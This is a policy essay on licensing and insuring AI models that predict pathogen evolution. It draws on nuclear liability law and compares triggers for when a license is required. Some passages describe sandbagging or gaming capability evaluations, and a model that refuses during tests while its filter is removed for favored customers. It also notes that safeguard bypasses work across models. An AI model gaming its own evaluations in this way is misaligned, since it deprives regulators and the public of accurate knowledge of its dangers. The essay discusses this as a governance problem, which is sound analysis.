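In the 1950s, the government wanted electricity companies to build nuclear reactors, but most refused without affordable insurance. Insurers had no accident records for setting prices. Together they offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, but a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. It committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance and capped liability at the total, $560 million.

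Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry in 1975. After an accident at a large reactor today, compensation would come from these sources in turn:

1. *Private insurance.* The owner must carry $500 million of coverage for each site, up from $450 million before 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium in 2025 as about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.
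2. *Retrospective premiums.* If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer provides about $15 billion.
3. *A surcharge.* A further 5% can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total from all sources to about $16.3 billion.
4. *Congress.* The companies owe nothing above that total. Congress must consider whether to provide more, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

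The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports these figures, along with an annual cap of $24.7 million per reactor on retrospective premiums. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

In return for the cap, reactor owners accept stricter liability. They are responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. If the NRC declares a severe release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owners must also waive most of their legal defenses. Victims must still show that the accident harmed them, but not that the company was careless.

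In 2024, Congress extended the NRC's authority to bring new reactors into the Price-Anderson system from the end of 2025 to December 31, 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). Reactors already in the system keep their protection for as long as they operate.

### Three Mile Island and the Supreme Court

The largest test of Price-Anderson so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the first layer held $140 million. Insurance adjusters were ready with money for living expenses by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million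 in claims and legal costs.

This is good evidence that the first layer can pay people quickly after a moderate accident, but it is of little use for judging the rest of the system. No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so no owner has had to pay a retrospective premium for one. The NRC also decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies kept their legal defenses.

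A year before the accident, the Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People who lived near two planned plants had argued that the cap unconstitutionally deprived them of full compensation. A lower court agreed, partly because it thought the cap would encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court held that the cap was a rational way to get private companies to build reactors, and that a guaranteed fund, the waived defenses and Congress's commitment to act were a fair substitute for the right to sue for full damages. It answered the concern about carelessness by noting that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that a company might suffer the largest losses from an accident at its own plant.

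A similar cap for AI might survive a similar challenge, but the Court's last argument would be weaker because an outbreak would not damage the prediction company's model. The company would lose its main asset only if customers left or the government revoked its license.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap subsidizes nuclear power by sparing the industry the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters say the Act compensates victims more reliably and quickly than an ordinary lawsuit might, and point out that it has cost taxpayers little. Both sides can be right, because even if the government never has to pay, the cap spares a company from having to buy more insurance or bear the risk itself.

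The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors, and damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident at one American site would be limited to $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

Economists have tried to estimate the yearly value of the guarantee. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used the price of the limited insurance available to estimate what full coverage would have cost. They valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year for the period after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in the method and reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million. With around 100 reactors, the correction lowers the total from about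 $2.2 billion a year to $230 million.

The lower estimate is still about twice what a site with one reactor now pays for private insurance, even before adjusting for inflation. But both estimates depend on the chance of an accident much worse than any the United States has had, and nobody can measure that chance directly.

Insurers may have judged the risk of a nuclear accident better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The NRC's 1975 study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain, so their estimate may partly reflect caution rather than foresight, though that caution could be useful for a new technology.

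### Why nuclear companies inspect one another

Retrospective premiums give every reactor owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. An accident there could cost the owner of 10 other reactors more than $1.6 billion.

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and share good practices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) explains how insurance supports INPO. Reactor owners also insure one another through a company they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires its members to join INPO. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up each site, and NEIL is currently the only company that provides it, so leaving INPO would be very difficult for a reactor owner. INPO once got a company's two top executives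 fired by taking warnings they had ignored to the board and the NRC.

But shared liability did not produce peer inspection by itself. Retrospective premiums had existed for four years before the industry created INPO, though they were then only $5 million per reactor. Trout also credits peer pressure, the threat of government action and the risk that one accident would ruin public trust in every plant. These causes are hard to separate because Three Mile Island strengthened them all at once.

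American Nuclear Insurers also inspects plants, and can add a surcharge to the premium of a site that does badly. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO normally keeps private, which suggests that insurers can tell a well-run plant from a poorly run one. The surcharge probably has little effect, since even doubling a $1.1 million premium would be a small expense for a nuclear plant. Losing insurance is a much stronger threat, because a plant can't operate without it.

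AI companies would have more trouble inspecting one another than nuclear companies do. Many electricity companies serve separate areas, so they lose little by letting another company's engineers see how they run a reactor. The prediction company's rivals would want to see its model, its customer list and the weak points in its security. An AI version of INPO would need a permanent staff who did not return to a competitor after each inspection. That would conflict with another nuclear practice Trout recommends, in which companies lend engineers to the mutual.

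### Proposals for AI

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems and change what victims can sue for. He objects in a summary of his proposals, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done. He prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

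Weil's answer to the judgment-proof problem is to award punitive damages when a small accident could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a company's practices caused $10 million of harm but also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $1 billion for the disaster that didn't happen, while the company still had money to pay. This is a clever way to make a company pay for risks that no insurer would cover, but it only works if a judge or jury can estimate the odds. It also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and there may not be one before a biological attack, because the attacker would try hard to avoid giving any warning.

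In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Their view seems more persuasive for a scientific predictor, because the harm might be enormous and hard to trace. Weil's more recent work could still help in designing a license. He now proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an advertisement for a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026). A small company with a dangerous biological model would need more coverage than a large one with a harmless chatbot.

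Trout follows the nuclear model more closely. In 2024, he proposed that developers of the most advanced models be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the kind of weapon involved. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap. He suggested that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably lead companies to do less business rather than take more care.

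By 2025, he had changed his mind and concluded that the race for customers and the neglect of rare disasters distorted AI companies' decisions more than their inability to pay for damage did. He had asked which companies could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that private insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably could not, though he was judging them by their 2025 finances.

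He therefore recommended that a few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, including biological ones. His proposal would bar them from using a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive would do little to make the prediction company safer, because the captive's managers would answer to the company's owners. The Price-Anderson Act is more lenient and allows self-insurance as part of the first layer, according to the text on OpenJurist.

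Like several of the bills in Congress, Trout's plan would probably leave out the prediction company, which is the kind of company that could not pay for an outbreak. Licensing could fix this by requiring every licensee to carry coverage.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers are a long way from offering this coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy might cover a loss without mentioning AI. Insurers have begun to remove this silent coverage. Since January 2026, standard forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

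The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The prediction company's model would probably meet this definition because it responds to questions, even if only with a probability.

Some specialist insurers sell policies written for AI that cover risks such as false answers, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and Trout expects insurers to exclude biological catastrophes too unless the law stops them.

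Price is another obstacle. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that coverage beyond $500 million might not be available. The annual premium for a $300 million policy would be $18 million to $30 million, compared with about $660,000 at the rate nuclear sites pay. The nuclear rate reflects decades of inspections at plants that change little, while the prediction company could have a new model every few months.

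Cyber insurance offers a mixed precedent. Trout finds that insurers have generally set premiums high enough to cover their total losses, even in years with major attacks. But he accepts that they have struggled to identify their riskiest customers, and would struggle with AI companies too. If the prediction company paid the same premium as a careless rival, the price would give it no reason to improve. Insurers could still refuse to cover a company without basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do with companies that don't require a second form of identification at login.

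### Six licensees instead of 95 reactors

If the government licensed six AI companies and required each to pay what Price-Anderson requires for one nuclear reactor, each would owe $165.9 million after an accident, for a combined total of about $1 billion. The table adds the first layer of insurance, using the largest AI policy now on sale.

| | Nuclear reactors | AI licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the pool | 95 | 6 |
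| First layer of insurance | $500 million | $50 million |
| Retrospective premiums with surcharge | $15.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Total per accident | $16.3 billion | $1.05 billion |

The AI pool would hold about 6% as much as the nuclear one. To match the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums, each AI company would have to be liable for about $2.6 billion. The largest technology companies could pay that, but it is more than the $2 billion prediction company is worth. If the company that caused the accident went bankrupt and could not pay its share, the others would have to cover that share too.

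Charging every AI company the same amount would also make less sense than charging the same amount for every reactor, since a nuclear company with more reactors pays more. An AI license could base each company's share on its revenue or, as Weil's approach suggests, on how dangerous its models are.

No arrangement of this size would pay for a severe pandemic. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone. The six companies' $1.05 billion would cover about 0.01% of that, and even the nuclear pool would cover less than 0.2%. The companies' pool would still be useful for a smaller outbreak. It would also give each company a reason to care about the others' safeguards, as long as each might owe enough to get its board's attention.

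The government would have to decide in advance what it would pay once losses exceeded the pool. International nuclear law provides a more explicit model for this than American law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, which provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that a government backstop for AI could come with conditions, such as security requirements and premiums paid to the government. In return, the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. Insurers could then price a danger that they could not test for themselves.

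### Connecting an outbreak to an answer

Investigators can usually tell which reactor released radiation, but after an outbreak they might not know whether anyone had engineered the pathogen. If someone had, the victims would need to find out who did it, whether that person had used a licensed predictor and whether its answers had made a difference. The person might have consulted three companies' predictors, a downloaded model and several published papers.

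Strict liability would help victims less than it seems to, because they would not have to prove that the prediction company was careless but would still have to prove that it contributed to the harm. The query records in the draft license would therefore be as important for compensation as for inspections. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that without suitable records, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from a flaw in an underlying model or from the way another company set it up.

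Fear of lawsuits can also make records harder to get. The same researchers point to evidence that insurers and their customers sometimes hide the results of an investigation because they could prove negligence in court. A license would have to require the company to hand over its records after a serious incident, even if its insurer's lawyers advised against it.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden on victims by letting the regulator make a finding like the NRC's determination of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Once the regulator found that a licensed system had probably contributed to an attack, the pool would start paying, and the companies could argue later about how to divide the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* anticipates disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A vague definition could leave victims waiting for years, while an overly broad one, covering any outbreak whose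 culprit had asked an AI a question, would turn the pool into general pandemic insurance.

### Misuse by customers

Price-Anderson covers accidents that result from theft or sabotage, so a nuclear company cannot escape liability by blaming a criminal. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel for advanced AI, treats this as a precedent for holding AI operators liable when their security is inadequate. The precedent fits the theft of a model well. Misuse by a paying customer is different, because buying electricity from a nuclear plant does not give a customer the means to cause a meltdown.

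Trout, Koyejo and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Past losses don't reliably predict what a determined attacker will do next, and the attacker will look for the company with the weakest checks. If six companies in a pool shared retrospective premiums equally, that company would pay only a sixth of them. The other five would have good reason to demand inspections, but also reason to oppose admitting any new competitor, whose safeguards they could not yet trust.

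An insurer might want to refuse payment if the prediction company had knowingly skipped its identity checks. This would discourage cheating but leave victims unpaid in the cases where the company deserved the most blame. The license could instead require the insurer to pay victims first and then let it recover the money from the company. The insurer would then have a strong reason to find out whether the company was doing the checks.

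### Losses that strike everyone at once

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely, but AI companies may have losses at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of the business market, and researchers have demonstrated methods that get past the safeguards of many models. If several licensees had built their predictors on the same model, one such method might work on all of them. Insurers now protect themselves from simultaneous losses by keeping coverage limits low and excluding failures in underlying models, which are some of the losses a licensee would most need to insure.

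Shared premiums have the same weakness. When one reactor has an accident, the owners of the others can normally keep selling electricity and use the income to pay their retrospective premiums. After an AI-assisted outbreak, the government might suspend all six AI licensees while it investigated, just as their premiums came due.

The outbreak would also strain insurers. During COVID-19, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for a pandemic. Insurers that covered business closures suffered heavy losses they had not foreseen, and a surge in attacks caught cyber insurers unprepared.

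Insurers might then stop selling the coverage that the license required. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded terrorism from many policies or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Without insurance, airlines could not fly and builders could not continue major projects until the government intervened. If AI licensees lost their coverage during an outbreak, even the most careful would have to stop selling predictions. To avoid this, the law could let the regulator accept paid, temporary government coverage from any licensee that passed an immediate inspection.

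## Tests of lists, compute thresholds and capability measures as license triggers

The draft license assumed that the prediction company's model had already met some test for needing a license. Lawmakers could base that test on a published list, the amount of computing used to train the model, a measurement of what the model can do, or the size of the company. Any of these triggers can miss a dangerous system or burden a harmless one.

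To compare the triggers, suppose the company spends $50 million a year on research and used 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train its model (both figures are invented). The model predicts how mutations help SARS-CoV-2 and seasonal influenza evade immunity, and it was trained partly on data from experiments in the company's own laboratory.

### Lists of agents, models and data

A list of pathogens is easy to check, because a laboratory either has Ebola virus or doesn't. An AI law could use the select agent list and require a license for any model that makes predictions about a listed pathogen. But the prediction company would not need a license, because the HHS list omits ordinary SARS-CoV-2 and seasonal influenza. The list does include SARS-CoV and certain hybrids of it with SARS-CoV-2. It makes little sense to restrict access to viruses that millions of people already carry, though a new variant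 that evaded their immunity could be very dangerous.

In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether genetic sequences could define select agents more precisely. Its report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, concluded that nobody could reliably predict from sequence alone whether a new organism would be dangerous, and that this would not change in the foreseeable future. A sequence could at best show whether an organism was close enough to a listed one to count as the same agent. AI models that make scientific predictions may be starting to weaken this finding. If they become able to predict danger reliably from sequence, the regulator might need a licensed model to decide what belongs on its list.

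Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers the pathogens it names and any unlisted microorganism, nucleic acid or protein that falls into one of three risk groups. The lowest group poses a moderate risk to individuals and a low risk to public health, and the highest poses a high risk to both. The Act can therefore cover a newly made virus that the government doesn't know about. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended copying this approach for AI, but the prediction company would have to assess its own model first, and it would save money by concluding that the risk was low.

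The closest thing to a list of dangerous models is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The researchers found 1,107 tools and examined 57 of them closely for abilities that would help someone misuse them, such as predicting which mutations let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received a "Red" rating, for high concern, and 15 received "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

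If the Red tools are the ones that Chan and colleagues describe as potentially dangerous, 8 of the 13 were already fully open, and a license could do little about those 8. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools.

A list of models would quickly go out of date. Developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, while HHS has to review the select agent list only every two years. A developer could also retrain a listed model and give it a new name. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static".

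A list of data might last longer. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological models to keep learning from large datasets, because scientists don't know enough of the underlying rules to do without the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Each level adds controls to those below it. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, the controls concentrate on new data about viruses. The most sensitive data link a genetic change to how easily a virus spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it evades immunity.

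The evidence for this approach comes from models whose developers left such data out. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2 showed a similar weakness. But further training restored some of Evo 2's ability, so a data trigger would have to apply again whenever someone trained a model on additional data.

The data levels determine who can see a dataset. Lawmakers could also use them as a trigger by requiring a license for any model trained on data from the upper levels. The prediction company's measurements of immune escape would probably fall in those levels, so this trigger would cover a company that the pathogen list missed. Inspectors could check the company's training records against its laboratory's output, though a dishonest company might omit a dataset.

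The trigger would miss models trained only on data already in circulation. High-risk data can't be recalled from the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. The trigger could also catch a harmless model that used high-risk data to improve a diagnostic test. The rules could slow an emergency response as well. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when researchers needed to share this kind of data with people they had never met.

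### Counting computation

The United States has used a computing threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order required reports, not licenses, and the Trump administration has since rescinded it.

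In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) compared the biological threshold with the compute used to train two well-known models. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations and would have been just over the threshold. RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than one four-hundredth of the threshold. Rivera thinks that designing proteins could create greater hazards than predicting their structures, yet only AlphaFold3's developer would have had to report.

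Two models are too few to show how often the threshold would have been wrong, but there are others like them. GEMME, a small program, ranked tenth of 72 models on ProteinGym, a set of tests for predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger models. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that anyone could train RoseTTAFold, a popular protein model, for about $10,000. A threshold low enough to catch such models would also cover a great many university projects, most of them harmless.

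Compute is at least fairly easy for an outsider to check, because the owner of a data center knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several things a law would have to settle before anyone could add up the total:

- whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data
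- whether to count a failed run twice if the developer restarts it
- what to count if a model keeps learning while customers use it.

A company close to the threshold would prefer the answers that kept it below, and the regulator might spend much of its time checking calculations.

A fixed threshold would also become outdated in two ways. Ordinary models will cross it as computing gets cheaper, and developers will find ways to build capable models with too little training compute to reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics by spending more computing on each answer. It was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year.

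### Measuring what a model can do

A capability-based trigger is meant to measure the danger more directly. Large AI companies have already set such triggers for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

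No test can measure these abilities directly, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. The company has to judge from indirect evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached its threshold, but it could not rule this out. A company that wanted to avoid a license could decide that equally unclear results did not prove danger.

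These thresholds are for general-purpose assistants that might guide a beginner through a long project. The prediction company's model answers one kind of question for people who already know some biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), developed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, fits that model much better. It sorts biological tools into four risk levels and recommends stricter checks for users who want a full copy than for those who send questions to a model on the developer's computers.

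| Risk level | Example | Who may send questions | Who may have a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Anyone | Identified, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene therapy virus that evade immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identified, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
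| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

A tool may belong at a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. The prediction company's model has at least the first of these features. It would probably be at level 3 or 4, depending on whether SARS-CoV-2 counts as a high-risk pathogen. At level 4, the company would have to verify each customer by a call or with government identification, and look for signs, such as publications, that the customer belonged to the scientific community. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that companies selling DNA already make more thorough checks on customers who order sequences resembling pathogens or toxins.

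Turning the levels into a legal trigger would take more work. Carter and Butchello say there is no established method for assigning a tool to a level, and they expect developers to use their own judgment, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. Two developers could reasonably put the same model at different levels. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but a company that could be prosecuted for running a level 4 model without a license would need to know in advance which level its model was.

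Rivera prefers capability thresholds to compute thresholds, but argued in 2025 that controlling access to biological tools was premature because experts had not agreed on which abilities to worry about and most universities could not afford to host a model and screen its users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward academics for releasing models openly and would see little merit in a restricted one. The cost objection is much weaker for the prediction company, which already hosts its model and has paying customers, but the disagreement over dangerous abilities would affect every licensee.

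### What the experiments have measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the most careful study of whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work, and it describes itself as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus from genetic material. Access to language models did not significantly improve their success, although Chan and colleagues report modest gains on intermediate steps. The researchers registered their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and they used independent judges.

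This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on beginners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, and it may not apply to newer models or better-trained users. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis arguing that such studies exaggerate how much hands-on experience a person needs. The method is also slow. The models dated from mid-2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, so if a license had depended on this trial, the company would have been selling the model for months before the regulator had the results.

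Computer-based tests give quicker and often more alarming results. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In the study of computer-only tasks, language models made novices far more accurate. A regulator might require licenses for nearly every leading language model if it relied on written tests, but for none if it relied on the laboratory trial.

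Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether 15 language models could operate specialized protein design tools, which is closer to the prediction company's business. The project was to redesign a protein from a virus that infects people. The paper withholds the name of the virus and other hazardous details. The researchers divided the project into one planning task and eight steps, scored each from 0 to 1, and had every model attempt each one 10 times.

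Seven of the models refused every task. Among the others, only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. It scored perfectly in every attempt on four steps, in 60% and 50% of attempts on two others, and in 30% on each of the remaining two, which required more knowledge of biology. Multiplying these rates gives it a 2.7% chance of completing all eight steps perfectly. The actual chance may be lower, because the researchers supplied the correct answers to earlier steps when a later one needed them.

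Eleven specialists attempted three of the tasks without AI assistance. Gemini 3 Pro scored above their average on planning (0.88 to 0.55) and on choosing the best designs (0.92 to 0.70), but below it on producing the designs (0.76 to 0.86). The specialists had only one to four hours per task, so Gemini's advantage in planning may partly reflect its speed.

The refusals are perhaps the most important result for a licensing agency, because it can't tell from them what those seven models could do if somebody got around their safeguards. The prediction company could likewise pass a test by having its model refuse dangerous questions, then remove the filter for favored customers. The agency would need to test the model with its safeguards off to learn what it can do, and with them on to learn how well they work.

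ABLE also shows why testing one model at a time can miss a danger. A language model might know too little biology to cause concern, and a protein tool might be too hard for most people to use, but the language model could operate the tool for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, focuses on this combination. The prediction company might therefore need a new test whenever it let customers connect AI agents to its service, even if its own model had not changed.

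### Why a score is not a measure of danger

Nobody made the ABLE designs in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether they would work. Cai and colleagues deliberately skipped this step because it could have been dangerous. All tests of this kind have the same limit, because they become less acceptable to run as they get closer to measuring real harm.

A score can also misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. The questions may have appeared in the model's training data, or the developer may have tuned the model to do well on them. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences with simple statistical shortcuts, such as the length of a sequence, without much understanding of biology. High scores on those tests would exaggerate the danger. Testers can also underestimate the danger when a model scores low, because a skilled user may get much better results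 from it than they did.

Rivera points out that the scores developers often use to grade specialized biological models are hard to translate into risk. These scores are rank correlations, which compare the order in which a model ranks mutations with the order found in experiments. The prediction company's model could get a perfect score of 1 by ranking every mutation correctly, even if none of them made the virus more dangerous to people. A model with a mediocre score could still identify the one mutation that mattered. Rivera suggests testing instead whether a model helps a non-expert design hazardous molecules, or harmless stand-ins for them, but few such tests exist for biological tools.

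If a high score triggers a license requirement, with its inspections and insurance, the company that knows the model best has the most to lose from an accurate result. It has a reason to use weak testers, stop early or choose questions its model will fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers an incentive not to investigate dangerous abilities in the first place. The public could end up knowing less than it does now, because it depends heavily on the companies' own research.

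The prediction company would have one difficulty in hiding its model's ability. Vaccine makers pay for accurate predictions of immune escape, the same ability that worries the regulator, so the company could hardly advertise the best predictions on the market and tell the regulator that they were poor. Inspectors could compare its sales material with its test results and penalize it if the two disagreed.

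Independent testers with secret questions would be a stronger protection, but they would need access to the model. Chan and colleagues describe how a company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that a particular model achieved a stated score without revealing the model. The method still takes substantial computing power for large biological models, and it can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities outside the test.

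### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid most of these measurements by regulating large AI developers as companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to regulating banks, where products change quickly and a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

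Accountants could check a trigger based on a company's spending, and it would go out of date slowly because the leading companies change less often than their models. It would avoid arguments over whether a retrained model is "new", since the company would be covered either way. It would also cover dangers that no test of a model can find, such as an employee who plans to steal it. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

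The sample law would not cover the prediction company, which spends 5% of the required amount. The spending and revenue thresholds in several bills before Congress would exempt it too. Even if the company spent $1 billion, the sample law would not apply, because it counts only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not design the trigger for narrow systems, and they concede that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should regulate risky systems behind the frontier.

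They do suggest that a different entity-based rule might work if only a manageable number of smaller companies posed a particular risk. A licensing law could cover any company that sells predictions about how genetic changes affect human pathogens, whatever its size. The company would have trouble hiding these sales from a regulator because it has to find customers. But the rule would miss a drug maker that kept a similar model for its own staff, and it might catch a small diagnostics company whose predictions were of no use to an attacker.

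### Combining the triggers

The table applies four of these triggers to four hypothetical operators. The compute column uses the 2023 thresholds, and the capability column assumes someone has carried out a competent test.

| Operator | Sensitive virus data | Compute | Capability | $1 billion in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction company | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| A university that adds public virus data to a downloaded model | No | No | Possibly | No |
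| A company with a very large model of protein structures, not focused on viruses | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot developer whose agents can operate biological tools | Perhaps not | Yes | Depends on whether the test includes the tools | Yes |

No single trigger works well for all four. Requiring a license when any one trigger applied would cover more of the dangerous systems, but also the protein structure company. Requiring one only when every trigger applied would cover almost nobody.

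A two-stage rule would probably work better. The first stage would use facts that an inspector can easily check. Operators would have to register and submit to independent testing if their model was trained on sensitive virus data, if they sold predictions about pathogens, or if their computing or spending was very high. The second stage would use the test results to decide who needed a license and how strictly licensees had to check their customers. The regulator could also order a test of an unlisted system, much as Canada's law covers unlisted pathogens. A company could no longer avoid regulation by not testing for dangerous abilities, because the duty to test would depend on facts it already knew.

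Suppose there are 1,000 biological models, of which 100 are dangerous, and a test that identifies 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If the regulator tested all 1,000, it would require licenses for 90 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. If a first stage instead selected 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones for testing, the regulator would test only 270 models and require licenses for 81 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. But 19 dangerous models would go unlicensed, up from 10. These figures are invented and assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. However good the test was, the first stage would miss a model that a small group trained on public data and never advertised.

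Checks further along would catch only some of what the triggers missed, since screening based on genetic sequences can itself miss AI-generated designs.

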